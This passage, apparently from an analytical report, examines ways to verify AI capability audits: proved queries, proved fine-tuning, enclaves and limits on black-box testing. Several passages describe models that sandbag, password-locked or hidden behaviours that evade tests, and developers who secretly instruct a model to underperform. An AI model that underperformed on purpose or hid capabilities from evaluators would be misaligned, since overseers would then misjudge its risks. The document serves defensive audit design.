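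But 100 million tokens is not many for an agent. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, it would cover two attempts at a single cyber task. One attempt at each of 200 tasks could use 10 billion tokens, which would occupy 100 chips for 65 days. The true figure may be lower, because such budgets can count the same history each time the model rereads it, and a prover might be able to reuse some of its work.

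The auditor can also ask for fewer proofs. A developer that wants a low score has no reason to fake a success, so the auditor can focus on the failures. Suppose the model solved 116 of the 200 tasks, but the developer altered its answers in 20 of the successful runs, leaving 96 apparent successes and 104 apparent failures. If the auditor picks 15 of those failures at random and demands a full proof of each run, it has about a 97% chance of catching at least one of the 20 false ones. That would keep 100 chips busy for five days instead of 65 days. A sample like this works only against widespread cheating, so the auditor should also demand a proof of any run whose answer looks suspicious.

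### Cheaper checks

*Maverick* and a few other recent designs avoid most of the extra work by checking less or revealing more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the developer's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. The developer commits to all the intermediate values of the calculation. The verifier picks one output value, checks that it follows from the values that feed into it, picks one of those at random, and continues back to the input.

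Anchuri and colleagues tried this test on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In their experiments, it always detected a model that behaved very differently from the committed one, and repeated queries make detection more likely. But the test doesn't prove that every step was right, so a developer might make a small change that spoils one command without being detected. It also reveals some of the model's internal values.

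With *Maverick* (2026), the server does no extra work, because the verifier keeps data calculated from the weights and uses it to check each answer. For Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes, that data takes up 3.3 gigabytes. But 2.1 of those gigabytes are the model's embedding table, the part of the weights that turns tokens into numbers. A developer that wants to keep all its weights secret couldn't give the verifier that table.

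Trusted hardware is still by far the fastest way to hide everything. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. At that ratio, the answers that take 65 days to prove would take less than a day to produce, and an enclave with an overhead of 5% would add about an hour. The enclave also keeps the auditor's questions secret, though both sides have to trust its makers. An auditor could run the whole search in an enclave and ask for cryptographic proofs of a few answers, for some protection in case the enclave was faulty.

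The developer may also have to run a slightly different model for the audit, since FlashProve and Sable, like Lim and Yong's system, prove the computations of a copy that uses whole numbers. Solberg's copy of Qwen2.5-32B scored 1.4 points below the original on MMLU and 0.6 points below it on a set of school mathematics problems. Behaviour can change more than these average scores suggest. On the mathematics problems, the copy of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, began 527 of its 1,319 answers by thinking aloud, compared with 92 for the original. The copy scored only 1.7 points lower than the original, but nobody seems to have measured how such a change affects an agent over thousands of steps.

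No developer is known to have opened a closed frontier model to proved queries. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use FlashProve.

### What the developer risks

Every answer reveals something about the model. South and colleagues warn that outsiders could use published test outputs to train a copycat model. Paying customers can already collect answers, but a capability auditor may be querying a version that never refuses, and the auditor's best setups will produce unusually good training examples. A contract can forbid the auditor to train on the answers, but it can't bind strangers who download a public file of proofs and answers. The answers may also repeat confidential text from the training data.

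By Solberg's estimate, about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would also leak the weights. An audit of 100 million tokens, split into pieces of 4,096, would need more than 24,000 proofs, so the auditor would have the weights before the audit finished.

FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment covers only about 16 million requests. The developer then has to prepare a new one, which takes about 39 minutes. Because the commitments are hiding, the auditor can't tell from the new one alone whether it contains the same weights, so the developer would have to prove that too. Infobae adds that FlashProve reveals the model's architecture, and that proving time could leak information about the weights. Sending proofs at fixed times, regardless of when they are ready, would probably remove most of the timing signal.

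A developer may also want to keep its standing instructions to the model secret. Song claims that FlashProve-Next can prove an answer while hiding those instructions and the model's private reasoning. This may suit a customer who only wants to know which model answered, but it would be a serious weakness in a dangerous-capability audit, because the developer could secretly instruct the model to do badly and the proof would still be valid. The auditor should insist on seeing all the instructions, or on a proof that there were none.

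Successful answers are the most sensitive. A good elicitation setup may produce working attack code or a usable laboratory procedure, and an auditor who stores thousands of such answers becomes a target for thieves. The developer therefore has good reasons to use few auditors, make them work on secure computers, and limit what they may ask and publish.

Limits on the number of queries directly weaken the search. Irregular's cyber tests allowed up to 1,000 turns per attempt, and each turn is a separate query, so one attempt at each of 200 tasks could need 200,000 queries for a single setup. A limit of 10,000 queries would cover only ten full-length attempts.

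A developer's refusals are harder to judge, because it may refuse the same questions whether it is protecting the public or its score. If the model solved 76 of the 200 tasks and the developer refused to let the auditor run 30 others, the score with that setup could be from 38% to 53%. The auditor should agree on acceptable grounds for refusal before the session starts, and should count each refused task as a possible success when comparing the result with a threshold.

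## What queries cannot reach, and what other proofs could add

Even if the developer answers every question, the auditor may never send the prompt that brings out a dangerous skill. Some skills appear only after further training, so no prompt can reveal them. Other kinds of proof could cover some of these skills, but they would take more resources.

### Rare prompts

Suppose a fraction *m* of the prompts that an auditor draws would reveal the capability. Each query misses with probability 1 − *m*, so *q* independent queries all miss with probability

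(1 − *m*)^*q*

If 1 prompt in 10,000 works, there is about a 37% chance that 10,000 queries all miss. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the auditor needs about 3/*m* queries, where *m* is the fraction of prompts that work, which is about 30,000 here. At 1,000 tokens per answer and the proving speed assumed earlier, proving 30,000 answers would take one chip about 19 days. If only one prompt in a billion works, the auditor needs about three billion queries, and the proofs would take one chip more than 5,000 years.

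The rule also works in reverse. After 30,000 misses in a row, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the prompts it might have drawn would work. But this bound applies only to the auditor's way of drawing prompts. An attacker may write prompts differently, and needs only one that works.

An auditor who learns from each answer can do much better than this formula, but only if partly correct setups raise the score. Suppose a skill appears only when five features of the setup are right, and each feature has ten options, which makes 100,000 combinations. If each correct choice raises the score a little, the auditor can find the right options one feature at a time, in at most 50 trials. If the score stays flat until all five are right, the auditor needs about 50,000 trials on average.

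Ordinary failures often give such signals. In the login page example, the failure with the bare prompt pointed to the missing terminal. But a password-locked model gives no sign when half the password is right.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a worst-case result for models that behave differently under a condition that tests rarely meet. If the number of queries times the chance of meeting the condition is about one or less, an evaluator can't reliably determine how risky the model is, even with adaptive queries. Measurements inside the model can avoid this limit, and the number of samples they need doesn't grow as the condition gets rarer. But they work only if they can detect the condition, and finding such a measurement may be the hardest part. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours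 are impossible to find efficiently from a model's outputs alone.

### The case for deeper access

Queries also leave the weights unchanged. An auditor who could only query OpenAI's gpt-oss might have found a prompt that got past its refusals, but couldn't have tested what a thief could do by training the model further.

A proved query is a form of black-box access, with better evidence of which model answered. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than this. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, but can't rule out failures without further assumptions. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and a developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing anything else.

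An auditor with white-box access to the model's weights can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the model's answer, which can guide the search when the answers alone give no signal. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activity directly, or fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the developer's documentation and internal test results, since these show where to look.

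They acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are as good as white-box ones. An attacker can also develop a prompt on an open model and then try it on a closed one, and some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. Having the weights therefore helps less with finding prompts than with fine-tuning, which has no black-box equivalent.

Later evidence mostly supports them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared attacks that change a model's weights or internal activity with attacks that change only its input. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of input attacks that the researchers had held back. Tampering may therefore give some warning of prompts that nobody has found yet. Charnock and colleagues also conclude that deeper access would reduce the number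 of missed capabilities, but Casper is a co-author, so their judgment is not independent.

The results of AISI's auditing game are more mixed. The blue team examined the models' internal activity and still recommended a sandbagging model, but fine-tuning exposed it. The case for letting auditors fine-tune models is therefore stronger than the case for letting them examine internal activity.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits. It argues that they work on any kind of model and that their results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The results are faithful for the questions the auditor asked, provided that the audited model is the one in use, which a commitment can help to establish. But the paper defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor should get, so it doesn't really contradict Casper and colleagues,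 who say that black-box access isn't enough.

### Proved fine-tuning

The auditor could choose training examples and ask the developer to prove that it used them. If *D* is the auditor's data and *ρ* is the training recipe, including its random numbers, the developer would prove that

∃ *W*, *W*′, *r*, *r*′ : Com(*W*, *r*) = *C*, Com(*W*′, *r*′) = *C*′ and *W*′ = Train(*W*, *D*, *ρ*)

The auditor could then send proved queries to the new weights, *W*′, which would have their own commitment, *C*′. The auditor would know that *W*′ came from the original model and that the developer hadn't chosen poor examples or stopped early. As with test questions, the developer would have to commit to *W* before seeing *D*.

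Researchers have proved training steps, though not yet in this form. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) did this for small image classifiers and a film recommender. The developer commits to a data set, trains in a random order, proves each update to the weights, and commits to the resulting weights. The image classifiers' accuracy came within 0.7 percentage points of that from ordinary training. The paper estimates that proving a full training run could cost as little as $282 if the developer accepted an accuracy loss of up to one percentage point.

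*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies proofs of training to language models. It covers LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. The proofs cover a whole training step, from reading the text to updating the matrices. In both systems the data belong to the developer and stay hidden, whereas an auditor would want to supply them. That change looks fairly easy, because a proof can take data as a public input.

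The system of Liang and colleagues needs less computation because it proves only how well a committed model predicts a text, although its name, zkLLMPoT, refers to a "proof of training". It can also compare the model with an earlier committed version, so an auditor could use it to check whether fine-tuning had worked. In one published case that Liang and colleagues cite, training on biomedical text cut the average loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, so the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token rose from about 27% to 37%. If a developer's fine-tuned model showed no such gain on unseen expert text, the auditor would have reason to suspect poor training. But a gain in predicting accounts of break-ins would not prove that the model had become better at carrying them out.

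In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published a design for much larger training runs:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a full description of the training procedure.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, and a device owned by the auditor records hashes of the traffic between the computers.
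3. The auditor picks steps and individual numbers at random. The developer reruns those steps and proves that the chosen numbers are right.

The miss-probability formula now helps the auditor. If at least 1% of the numbers in a step are false, the probability that 4,605 random checks all miss them is at most about 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or 10⁻²⁰. The probability of a miss is higher if a smaller share of the numbers is false.

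| Work | Model | Time or cost | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Image classifier, about 3.5 million parameters | 48 to 328 seconds, depending on precision | One training step on one image |
| Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments | One LoRA step on one text |
| Liang and colleagues | Language models, 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds, plus commitments | One reading of 512 tokens, no training |
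| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Language model, 405 billion | Estimated 2 to 10% of the training cost (not built) | A random sample of a whole training run |

The slowest model that Liao and colleagues tested took about 13 minutes per step in total. At that rate, one pass through 300 demonstrations, roughly the number Greenblatt and colleagues needed to unlock multiple-choice skills, would take about 2.8 days on one chip. That is practical, but a frontier model would take longer, as would a cyber agent's long transcripts.

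For gpt-oss, OpenAI imagined a worst-case attacker who would spend at least a million dollars on computing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate that earlier proof methods multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a million-dollar run would cost $500 billion. Their own design would avoid most of this cost by proving only samples. It would also check the computation in the number format that chips use, instead of a whole-number copy. But they list 13 unsolved problems and expect a proof of concept to take about three years. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which was OpenAI's main tool in the gpt-oss study.

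With a finished version, the developer could also promise before training to skip a certain phase, or to keep the share of data that a public classifier flags below a set limit, and then prove that it had kept the promise. This might rule out large-scale training of a model to fail cyber tests. But a small set of examples that teach this could stay under the limit, and a model might learn to sandbag without any of them.

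Proved fine-tuning gives the best score that the auditor's data and recipe produced. Better demonstrations or longer training might have produced a higher one.

### Proved measurements inside the model

The second half of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system lets an auditor specify any function of the committed weights and data. The developer computes it and releases only the result, with a proof. Their examples include a copyright audit, which compares features extracted from each training image with those of a protected work. For a set of about 1,000 flower pictures, the audit cost $108.

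The same approach could apply to a probe, a simple formula that uses a language model's activations to estimate, for instance, whether the model is hiding an answer. Proving the probe's output should take little extra computation, because a proof of the model's answer already covers the activations and a simple probe adds little more than one weighted sum. The auditor would learn the probe's output without seeing the activations.

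Interventions take more computation because each altered model needs its own run. Tice and colleagues' noise test uses 500 damaged copies. If each copy answered 30 questions with 1,000 tokens apiece, the developer would have to prove 15 million tokens. For the model with 100 billion active parameters, that would take one chip about ten days, plus the time to commit to the copies. Nobody seems to have measured how much computation either kind of proof needs on a large language model.

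The auditor needs a proof of an entire gradient-guided search for prompts only when the developer reports finding none that work, because a half-hearted search could also find nothing. If the developer does find a prompt that works, an ordinary proved query is enough to confirm it.

It is harder to establish what a measurement means than whether it is accurate. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't pander. But a proof can show only that particular classifiers failed, and a better one might succeed. A positive result can also mislead. In the auditing game, harmless quirks triggered the deception detectors.

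An auditor who can't see activations will also find it hard to design a good probe. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors get full access to a mock model, develop their tests on it, and then submit those tests to be run on the real model. This would suit proofs well if the mock model were similar enough to the real one.

### White-box work in an enclave

An enclave could run all these tests at close to their ordinary cost. The developer would load the weights, and the auditor would load programs to fine-tune the model, examine its activity, or search for prompts. Only results that both sides had agreed on would leave the enclave. If the overhead is 5%, as Nvidia reports, the enclave would add about $50,000 to the cost of a million-dollar attack, though training across many chips might add more.

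The main difficulty is that the auditor's program has access to the weights and could smuggle them out in its results. Strict output limits reduce this risk but also make it harder for the auditor to find out why a test failed. Casper and colleagues note that even seemingly harmless measurements, such as products of weights and activations, may let someone reconstruct the weights. They suggest a procedure for developers to contest particular requests.

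Enclaves are also awkward to operate because, as Charnock and colleagues note, all parties have to be online at the same time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make the hardware, which is a serious weakness if rival governments have to rely on the results. They estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to arrive.

A developer could instead let auditors work directly with the weights in a secure room on its premises. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. But outsiders would have to take the auditors' word for what they found.

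Auditors in an enclave or a secure room can try far more than proofs alone would allow, but their best result still depends on their skill and how much time they have.

### Could anyone prove an upper bound?

An upper bound would need a proof about every prompt, including those nobody has tried. Such proofs exist for tiny models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and co-authors studied single-layer transformers whose only task was to pick the largest number in a short list.

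The obvious method is to run the model on every list. This is easy with 64 possible numbers and four places, which give 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists. Gross and co-authors looked for shorter proofs. If researchers understand how the model finds the largest number, they can work out the worst case for a whole group of similar lists at once. A checking program then takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all lists. The better the explanation, the shorter the proof can be and the closer its guarantee comes to the true accuracy. However, small errors that the explanation doesn't cover build up, which Gross and co-authors identify as a key obstacle.

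*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two successors, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, but presents the method as a way to judge explanations of models, not to certify large models. Gross and co-authors suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. These might help with larger models, but they would miss a rare prompt.

These proofs also give a lower bound on accuracy, but a safety case needs an upper bound. The method could in principle provide one by proving that the model gets at least a certain share of inputs wrong. But even that would limit only the average accuracy over inputs, not the highest accuracy any setup could reach.

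Without a good explanation, the only option is to try every prompt. At a million prompts per second, running just the four-token prompts from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about three million years. Cryptography doesn't help, because a short proof saves the verifier work but the developer still has to do the whole calculation.

A bound over every prompt would also be useless, because some prompts contain the answer and any model that can copy text will get those right. The bound therefore has to cover only the prompts an attacker could write within the budget *B*, and nobody has a mathematical definition of those.

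New tools make such a definition harder still, because they change what the model can read. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a master's student, gives a simple example. A system has to say whether two random bits differ, but it can see only one of them. However long it reasons, it will be right half the time on average. If a tool shows it the other bit, it can be right every time. A correct proof that the system couldn't exceed 50% would stop applying as soon as someone added the tool.

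Altered weights raise the same problem, because a bound on *W* doesn't apply to *W*′. A bound on every version that an attacker could train would have to cover all possible training data within the budget.

A developer can, however, prove an upper bound for a finite list of setups. Suppose an auditor names 40 prompts, five scaffolds and three versions of the weights, two of them fine-tuned on the auditor's own data. That makes 600 setups, and the developer could prove that none of them scored above 46% on the committed test. Proved fine-tuning, internal interventions and work in enclaves would make the list longer, but a setup outside the list could still score 90%.
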